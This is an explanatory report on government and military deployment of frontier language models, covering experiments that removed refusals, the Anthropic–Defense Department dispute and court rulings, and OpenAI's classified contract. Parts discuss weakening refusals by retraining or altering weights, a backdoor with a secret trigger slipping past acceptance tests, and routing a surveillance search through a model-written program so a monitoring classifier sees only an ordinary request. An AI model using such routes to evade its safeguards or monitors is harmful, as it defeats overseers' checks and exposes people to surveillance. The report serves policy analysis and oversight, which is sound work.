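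Training a model to answer more questions in one field can weaken its refusals in others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues at the University of Southern California and Amazon tested this in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using two small open models with about seven billion parameters each. They trained the models to stop refusing requests about either cybersecurity or a broad category of dangerous acts, which they called "safety", and then measured refusals in seven areas. The table shows scores out of 100 for one of the models, Mistral 7B, in five of those areas.

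| Area of the test prompts | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with examples from other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 94 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 18 |

Most of the unintended damage from removing the cybersecurity refusals was in safety. Removing the safety refusals had much wider effects and nearly eliminated refusals on cybersecurity. The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, also became much less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests; its score fell from 93 to 13.

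The last column shows the results when the researchers tried to repair this by mixing examples of refusals from the other areas into the training. This fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but only partly restored its refusals on bias. A different training method, which taught the model from sample answers, restored both but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 3 points for Mistral and almost 9 for Qwen.

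The researchers also checked whether the original Mistral model's internal activity could help predict which refusals would weaken. Refusals tended to weaken together in areas whose prompts produced similar internal activity, so a developer might be able to predict before training which other refusals are at risk.

The experiment gives a developer a reason to retest a model's refusals across many subjects after changing them in one. It does not show that Claude Gov has the same weakness, because the models tested are far smaller than Claude and a large company can use more data and test more carefully.

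FitzGerald and colleagues found another drawback when they altered the weights of EdgeRunner's own model to suppress refusals. The share of the veterans' questions that it answered rose from 3 to 69.5 percent, but its average score on other military tasks fell by 2 percent and its score on a test of common misconceptions fell by 13 percent. When they raised the share of questions answered to about 93 percent, the average military score fell by 14 percent. The model's reasoning was wrong more often, though no shorter than before.

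The researchers want military models to keep many other safety behaviours, such as refusing to reveal personal information or impersonate people, but their alteration also weakened refusals outside military work. At the milder setting, the model refused only 57 percent of a set of harmful prompts unrelated to military work, and at the stronger setting it refused 10 percent. The researchers regard the technique as a stopgap and recommend training military models without the unwanted refusals from the start, though they have not yet shown that this would preserve the other safety behaviours.

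### Published test results

No test results appear to be public for Claude Gov or for the government versions of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to the court order, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from customers about Claude's performance, but this is weak evidence of accuracy or safety. The Defense Department and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, comparing its responses with those of earlier models and people. The order does not include their findings.

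EdgeRunner's figures are the closest thing to published results, but they concern the company's own models, and it has not released the veterans' questions. The larger developers could run a similar experiment and publish useful results without revealing secrets. They could put the same unclassified questions to the public and government versions of a model and report how often each refused, both on military subjects and on others.

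## Licence terms and the dispute with Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

A developer's contract may forbid some uses of a model even if the model will answer almost anything. The Defense Department had used Claude under such limits since 2024. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, it pressed Anthropic to drop the remaining limits, and Anthropic refused. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom someone might sabotage government systems. Anthropic sued, and the court filings are the best public evidence of what a developer can still do to its model once it runs on a classified network.

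### The prototype agreements of 2025

By July 2025 the department had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes of AI tools for the armed forces. Each was worth up to $200 million, though the department did not promise to spend the full amount.

The companies signed other transaction agreements, federal contracts that Congress has exempted from most ordinary procurement rules. The department often uses them for prototypes because they attract companies that do not usually sell to the armed forces. These companies avoid much of the paperwork and can negotiate terms, including who owns what. If a prototype succeeds, the department can often give the same company a production contract without a new competition.

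This freedom leaves more questions for the two sides to settle themselves. Under an ordinary defence contract, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute with the government, as Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for lawyers who advise defence suppliers. Under an other transaction agreement, the company has this duty only if the parties write it in.

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of documents on the four agreements through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Many are heavily redacted, but they show that the two sides agreed to exchange a good deal of knowledge as well as software.

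| From the companies | From the department |
|---|---|
| Access to their best language models | Money, up to $200 million for each company |
| Briefings on how the models perform and how they may improve | Briefings on military missions and threats |
| Comments on the department's AI strategy | Its plans for adopting AI |
| Forecasts of the risks of coming models | Datasets for testing models on military tasks |

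Google also agreed to brief officials, in classified and unclassified sessions, on how US adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to join the department in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

The risk forecasts were supposed to keep the department from being surprised by the next generation of models. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She said their forecasts so far had contained little evidence and favoured dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The department still has good reason to ask developers for forecasts, because they know their unreleased models best, but it needs someone independent to check what they submit.

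The department later added items to its purchase list and blacked out their descriptions. According to The Intercept, it was negotiating these additions with Anthropic when the two fell out.

### What a licence gives the government

A licence gives the government permission to use a model. The developer still owns the weights and can sell access to other customers.

Defence procurement rules require officials to buy commercial software under the licence the company offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the department's needs. A usage policy can therefore become a term of a military contract. Anthropic's policy applied to the department indirectly, through contractors that agreed to the policy and offered Claude on their platforms.

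In August 2025 the department published guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes. According to Trope, the guidance aims to obtain the rights the department needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system for as long as it is in service. The department usually asks suppliers for the data it needs to install, operate and maintain equipment and to train users. Rights to that data do not normally cover upgrades, which the department used to buy from the original manufacturer. This led to "vendor lock", where only one company can do the later work and so faces no competition on price.

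The problem predates frontier AI models. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Army and Air Force had trouble changing their maintenance plans for several systems, including the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport aircraft, because they lacked rights to technical data.

A language model is harder to maintain independently than an aircraft. To upgrade a model without its developer, the department would need a copy of the weights, permission to retrain them and people who know how to do it. To build a successor, it would also need the training data and methods, which companies guard closely. In practice, the department depends on the developer for the next version.

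Permission to use a model for any lawful purpose does not solve this problem, because a contract could grant that permission and still forbid the department to retrain Claude's weights.

### "Any lawful use"

The department asked Anthropic for broader permission in autumn 2025, while the two were discussing putting Claude on the unclassified platform GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Intercept describes the deal that eventually failed as covering classified networks, so the talks seem to have widened.

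On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers, ordering officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" wording into every departmental contract for AI services. According to *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a law firm's summary (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026), the department wanted usage policies to impose no limits beyond those already in statute. It also wanted models without ideological "tuning", and access to the newest versions within 30 days of their public release. The 30-day target shows how much the department relies on developers for upgrades, despite its guidance of the previous August.

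An "any lawful use" term permits whatever the law does not forbid, and no US statute bans autonomous weapons outright. The department's policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a defense secretary can change it. The law regulates surveillance of Americans more tightly, although government agencies can buy some commercial data about them without a warrant.

### The talks and the ultimatum

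Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei wrote that the two limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' abilities and failures, and that the company was not second-guessing how the department operated. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

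Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The only detailed account in the court record comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. She said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats seem hard to justify together, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that they need it.

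Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and other agencies that depended on it six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this.

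Agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury and the State Department began ending their use of Claude, and NNSA told Anthropic to stop work. On 5 March the Defense Department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products from all their systems.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two did not reach a deal.

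US forces kept using Claude during the transition. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

### Who should set the limits

The department argues that elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them must decide which lawful missions go ahead, and that a supplier should have no veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on, because this creates uncertainty for the people using it. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the department.

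The uncertainty could be real, because "mass surveillance" has no precise boundary and an officer planning an operation might not know whether Anthropic would consider it a breach. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Exceptions would loosen the ban, but a phone call during an attack is a poor way to arrange them. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

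Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation and accepted that the department makes military decisions. Its limits were already in force while a Defense Department agency spent 18 months vetting the company and then cleared it for Top Secret work.

Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at a court hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A contract could prevent this by fixing the limits for its whole term, though the company could still ask for more limits at renewal.

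Anthropic's Amodei told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might buy phone location records, collect public posts and add government files it is already allowed to consult, and each step may be lawful. In the past, no agency had enough analysts to combine such records into profiles of millions of people, which gave most people some protection. A language model could do much of that work, and the result might be legal only because Congress had never considered it.

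Anthropic also warned that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. It said that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them. But Parnell did not address the argument about legal surveillance, and a spokesman's statement does not bind later officials.

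A stronger reply is that Congress should close gaps in the law. If suppliers close them by contract instead, Americans' protection from surveillance depends on which company wins the work, and the department can get around one company's refusal by hiring another. Anthropic can answer that it was deciding only what it would sell.

A company has a stronger case for limiting the use of its model in weapons than in surveillance. A warning that Claude is not reliable enough to choose targets resembles any manufacturer's warning about unsafe use, and the developer has the best evidence for it. The surveillance limit depends more on a judgment about rights and law, on which a company has no special authority. Ordinary contract law still does not oblige the company to sell.

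Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the companies' limits are as firm as they say. She pointed out to The Intercept that all four companies, including Anthropic, had signed contracts in 2025 that mentioned "autonomous systems". That phrase could also cover unarmed drones or software agents, so the public can learn little from it about the companies' limits. The version of Anthropic's policy that applied to the department had always banned lethal autonomous warfare.

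None of these arguments explains why the department had to do more than stop buying Claude. Its work with Google on Project Maven, in which the company's software identified objects in drone footage, had ended more calmly. Over 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the project, and Google did not seek another contract for it. Google later won other work from the armed forces and the CIA, as Trope notes.

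### What Anthropic could do after delivery

In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its limits. He called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he said it was reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

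Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said that Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, they said, the weights stay the same, so the model cannot drift, and the company cannot access the model, change it, turn it off or see what users ask. To change Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the department and the cloud provider test before anyone uses it.

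The government did not contest this account, but it changed its own argument. Michael's next declaration, dated 24 March, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the department now feared Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its model before delivering it.

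| Could Anthropic do this on a classified network? | Department | Anthropic | Outcome in the California case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read users' prompts | Gave no evidence that it could | No | Undisputed |
| Change a model already in use | Yes, in early and mid-March | No | The department dropped the claim |
| Shut the model off | Yes, in early and mid-March | No | The department dropped the claim |
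| Hide a harmful change in a new version | Yes | The department and cloud provider test each version first | The judge found no evidence that the tests would miss it |

Anthropic's account comes from its own executives, who had good reason to play down their power over Claude. Better evidence for it is that the department produced no counterexample, though it could examine its own systems and had strong reasons to contradict the executives. The department told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it did not claim to have found any.

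The risk from a new version is harder to dismiss. The department's tests use prompts that imitate the work the model will do, so they can catch a general decline in quality but could easily miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. The department therefore had a better technical argument than its thin evidence in court suggested. But that argument applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind, so its case depended on the claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

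The department can keep running the old version, so Anthropic's main power after delivery is to withhold the next one. Anthropic has much more power before delivery, because it decides through training what the model will refuse. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but those involved no interference after delivery.

The case also showed that a developer may learn how its model is being used through conversations with contractors. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the department's software contractors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or ethics. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. Without such conversations, a developer may know very little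 about how its model is used. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

These findings apply when the developer hands over a finished model and others run it. A developer that operated the service itself, or had engineers working beside the users, could see and do more.

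### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the department's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company must challenge an exclusion under the 2018 Act directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, and they have had opposite results.

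| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm, under the law's definition | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Request to block the designation during the case | Granted, 26 March | Refused, 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which in her view is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that argues openly about contract terms.

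The department had broken its own procedures as well. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work, but did not discuss any that he had considered. Lin set the designation aside and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She did not require anyone to buy Claude, and said the department was free to choose its suppliers.

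The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. When it refused to suspend the other designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. Anthropic put its possible losses in 2026 at several billion dollars. Under the order, contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. The judges also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

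At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the concern about a supposed off switch, Axios reported, because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Swingle said the main issue was trust. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the department could deal with any distrust by not buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

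Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao ruled for the department on 25 September, finding "ample support" for its conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court held that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 Act and the Constitution, and that he was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over how to apply the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

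The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. An American company with no record of sabotage fits more easily into a definition that covers "any person" than into one that requires an adversary. The 2018 Act normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond, but the department used the Act's exception for urgent cases. The courts also disagree on the constitutional questions.

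On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that contractors can no longer tell what might count as a supply chain risk.

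In late November the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, but it shows that the court is willing to overrule its own panels.

Until a higher court changes either result, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while other agencies may use it. Contractors may also be able to use Claude for some work in their own offices. Government lawyers said in the California case that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or as a general tool for writing software for the department's national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to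 Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley. Whether the 2018 Act also allows these uses is less clear.

Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, it may not get its military work back. By September the department had moved most of its classified work to other models, and Lin's ruling allows the department to keep using them.

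## OpenAI's agreement for classified use, February 2026

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Defense Department on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. The agreement allows the department to use OpenAI's models across its classified networks. OpenAI published several clauses the next day, and The Intercept later obtained a redacted copy of the contract, so more of its wording is public than that of any other contract for classified deployment. Most of the contract is still secret, and OpenAI is the only source for many of its terms.

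### From signing to amendment

The talks began only two days before the signing, according to the blogger thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted the company had rushed. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter backing Anthropic, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Altman went back to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, and on 2 March announced extra wording on surveillance.

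Axios reported at the time that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not signed it. OpenAI presents it as part of the agreement. The contract that The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, so it cannot be used to confirm that the new wording is part of the agreement.

The agreement was OpenAI's first direct contract with the Defense Department for its classified networks. OpenAI's o3 had already been running on a classified network at Los Alamos since 2025, and Microsoft had been selling OpenAI's models in its Top Secret cloud, although *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) describes the deal as OpenAI's first classified work.

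### The clauses

OpenAI announced three "red lines" for its work with the department. The clauses it published are narrower.

| Red line | Published wording | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information; since March, no intentional domestic surveillance | Monitoring under some constraint; surveillance that is incidental |
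| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The main clause allows use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI has not identified these protocols or explained who writes them.

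Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the wording leaves the department to interpret the limits placed on it. She thinks this is why officials accepted from OpenAI what they had refused Anthropic. Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's contract refers to laws and policies that the government applies. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) also quotes Altman telling his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

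Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that critics put too much weight on one contract clause. She said that OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" but required the department to list in the contract the laws that constrain it. She also thinks technical controls are often more reliable than contract terms.

The weapons clause relies on Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each attack. Altman promised "human responsibility" for the use of force, but a commander could be responsible for an attack without having chosen the target. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) pointed out that this promise is close to the department's policy and doesn't go as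 far as Anthropic's limit.

The surveillance clause depends just as heavily on existing rules, which have permitted extensive surveillance. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, gives examples in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026). For example, the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, one of the laws OpenAI cites as a safeguard. The NSA ran those programmes, and OpenAI has since excluded the agency from the contract, but the example shows how much a lawful-use standard can allow.

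### Whether the contract fixes today's law

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen the contract's limits. Little in the published clauses supports this claim.

| Authority | Subject | How the clauses refer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures | By name |
| National Security Act | Organization of the intelligence agencies | By name and year, 1947 |
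| FISA | Electronic surveillance and other collection for foreign intelligence | By name and year, 1978 |
| Executive Order 12333 | How intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information | By number |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Use of the armed forces to enforce civilian law | By name |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | By number and date, 25 January 2023 |

Only the weapons directive's date identifies a particular version. Congress passed FISA in 1978 but has amended it many times, so the year is part of the law's name. The surveillance clause also requires compliance with "applicable" directives, which would ordinarily mean whichever ones are in force when someone uses the model.

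Even the directive's date may offer little protection against later policy changes, because it appears in a sentence about testing weapons. The sentence that limits OpenAI's role in weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. If a later defense secretary dropped the requirement for human judgment over drones at sea, the department could argue that no policy requires human control there and that the clause no longer applies.

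thezvi wrote that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's claim, though he thought there was a case for it on the weapons directive. Tillipman is more cautious, because the full agreement might contain a clause that locks in the versions. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing that clause, if it exists.

Holding a law's text constant would not prevent its interpretation from changing. In 2001, Justice Department lawyers wrote secret memos defending dragnet surveillance, and Laperruque notes that the executive branch treated them as law for years before revoking them. He adds that the branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying Americans' data without a warrant, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice.

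### The March amendment and bought location data

The wording of 2 March provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. It also states that the department "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially bought personal data.

Its effect is easiest to see with location data. Phone apps record where their users go, and brokers sell the records to customers including the armed forces. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of those users were American, the purchase would have covered 980,000 Americans.

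Suppose a military unit lawfully buys such a file and wants an OpenAI model to analyse it. Before the amendment, the contract protected only "private information". Axios noted that this left out location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. The ban on "unconstrained" monitoring was also weak, since a unit could cite almost any internal rule as a constraint. The table gives a plausible reading of three requests.

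| Request | Before 2 March | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a named American's phone for a month | Arguably allowed with a foreign intelligence purpose | Barred |
| List everyone who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then travelled to New York | Arguably allowed with a foreign intelligence purpose | Disputed |
| Search for a foreign suspect's contacts in a file that includes Americans | Probably allowed | Probably still allowed, if the unit treats the Americans' data as incidental |

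The request about the mosque adapts an example from Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, whom thezvi quotes. Carson imagined how an "evil" department lawyer might defend such a search. The lawyer would say that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA, which covers intercepting communications but not analysing data that the government has lawfully bought. The lawyer would also say that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply following someone over time, so a single search is neither. Finally, the lawyer would rely on the odd phrase "the Department understands", which is weaker than a plain prohibition.

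Carson did not predict that the department would read the clause this way. He thought the amendment would be a welcome restriction that goes beyond current law if officials applied it in good faith. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer quoted by thezvi, called it a significant improvement with respect to surveillance but said that nobody could be sure without seeing the whole contract.

The word "intentionally" may be the bigger weakness, because agencies generally treat Americans' data in a bulk purchase as incidentally collected, even when they know in advance that the purchase will include it. Tillipman suggests two possible fixes, neither of which is in the published wording: defining "domestic surveillance" to include such foreseeable results, or requiring special handling whenever a model produces information about a particular American.

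OpenAI's public assurances went further than the clauses. A spokesperson, Kate Waters, told The Verge that nobody could use the system to analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way", according to a copy of the article on TechYes. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that qualifiers such as "open-ended" and "unconstrained" fall short of a complete ban and leave leaders discretion. The mosque search is a good test of the assurance because it covers everyone in the file but is meant to answer a narrow question.

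A technical safeguard might not detect the search either. Location files usually identify phones by code numbers, without names or nationalities. An analyst could also ask the model to write a short program that finds phones present at two places, and then run the program on millions of records without using the model again. OpenAI's safeguards could check only the programming request, which would look ordinary.

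### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

Altman and OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the contract. OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" this but did not publish a clause containing it. It is unclear how hard the exclusion would be to lift. OpenAI said that would require "a new agreement", while Axios quoted Altman as saying it would take "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract.

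Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful because of the NSA's powers and history. He asks whether NSA staff could use the models while serving in a joint task force, or have another part of the department run a search for them. The published terms do not make clear whether the exclusion covers the intelligence staffs of combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations.

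The exclusion also does not clearly apply to OpenAI models that agencies get from another company. Intelligence agencies can already use them through Microsoft's Top Secret cloud. TechRadar reports that the Defense Department used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft in 2023, when OpenAI prohibited military use.

In March 2026 OpenAI also agreed to sell its models to US agencies through Amazon's cloud for classified and unclassified work. *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (Sriram, 2026) reports that the arrangement supports the Defense Department contract. OpenClawAI, a little-known website, reports that Amazon must notify OpenAI before giving intelligence customers access. If that is right, the companies expect such customers, though under separate terms.

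In August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, but the deputy director did not name the companies taking part. Testing a model is different from using it for intelligence work, and OpenAI has not announced a new agreement with the NSA for either.

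### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI promised to supply its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone. It argued that the contract could not support fully autonomous weapons because such weapons need models that run on edge devices.

This is partly right. A drone that has to dodge obstacles cannot wait for a distant data centre to respond, and an enemy may jam its radio link. A frontier model is also far too large to run on a drone's computer.

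But a model can choose a target without flying the drone that attacks it. For example, surveillance aircraft could send pictures to a classified data centre, where a model picks out a vehicle and writes an attack order. Other software could then pass the order to a drone, which flies to the coordinates using its own small program. If no person approved the order, the weapon system would be autonomous, even though OpenAI's model ran only in the cloud.

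The delay would often be tolerable. It would be too long for steering around a tree but short enough for attacking a parked truck. The rough speed limit calculated earlier for a model with a trillion weights on Venado was 46 tokens a second. At that speed, a 50-token order would take about a second to write. Sending a signal through a high-orbit satellite and getting a reply adds roughly half a second.

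Glover reports that an unnamed source made a similar point to The Verge, saying that much of the work of identifying and tracking targets already happens in the cloud. Bloomberg also observed that cloud networks can run automated decisions, but added that operators can control a cloud system more easily and cut it off if something goes wrong. That is an advantage over a model installed on thousands of drones, provided someone notices the problem in time.

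Bloomberg reports that OpenAI joined a team competing for a $100 million prize to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, which the company said complied with its usage policy. The project does not obviously cross the red line, because a person still gives the command, but it shows that a language model can help operate weapons without guiding them in flight.

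Cloud-only deployment therefore usefully limits where the weights go. To keep the models out of autonomous weapons, OpenAI would also need to see what other software does with their outputs, and it has not said that it can. The limit is also not a general company rule, since OpenAI gave o3's weights to Los Alamos to run on the laboratory's own machine.

### Running a safety stack behind the air gap

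OpenAI said it would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, which includes the models' trained refusals and the classifiers around them. It also promised not to supply models without safety training. Trained refusals are the easiest part of the stack to deliver because they are in the models' weights, so they work without a connection to OpenAI.

Classifiers need more upkeep. OpenAI would have to install them between the users and the model, ensure that no application could bypass them, and replace them as people found ways around them. Each replacement has to cross the air gap and may need a security review. The best examples for improving a classifier would be real requests it had misclassified, but only cleared staff could examine them. OpenAI has not said how often it can update the classifiers or whether the department must approve each change.

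OpenAI also said the classifiers would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. To do that, it would need to receive the classifiers' results and probably read the requests that triggered them. Microsoft's and Amazon's usual terms are an obstacle because they keep users' prompts from model developers. The February contract may include an exception, but neither OpenAI nor the department has published one.

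Reviewing the results would also take many people. As an invented example, suppose users send a million requests a day, of which 100 cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest would raise about 5,090 alerts, only 90 of them genuine. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 53 people with security clearances working eight-hour days. The same problem arises with any rare kind of misuse. The government would more readily accept giving OpenAI only a daily count of alerts, but a count would not show which alerts were genuine.

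Even a reviewer who reads the whole exchange may not be able to judge it, because much of the relevant information would be outside the conversation. A request to rank ten buildings by military importance could come from a planning exercise or from a system that will bomb the first building on the list. Whether a search of location data is lawful depends on who bought the data and why.

The safety stack also conflicts with the permission for "all lawful purposes". Tillipman asks which one prevails if a classifier blocks something lawful. She thinks Hegseth's January memorandum against usage policy limits could also apply to technical limits. Mulligan gave a different account of the talks, saying the department's position was "refuse whatever requests you want", as long as OpenAI did not use its policies to govern operations.

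Altman seemed less sure that the department would always put up with refusals. He told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the department wanted.

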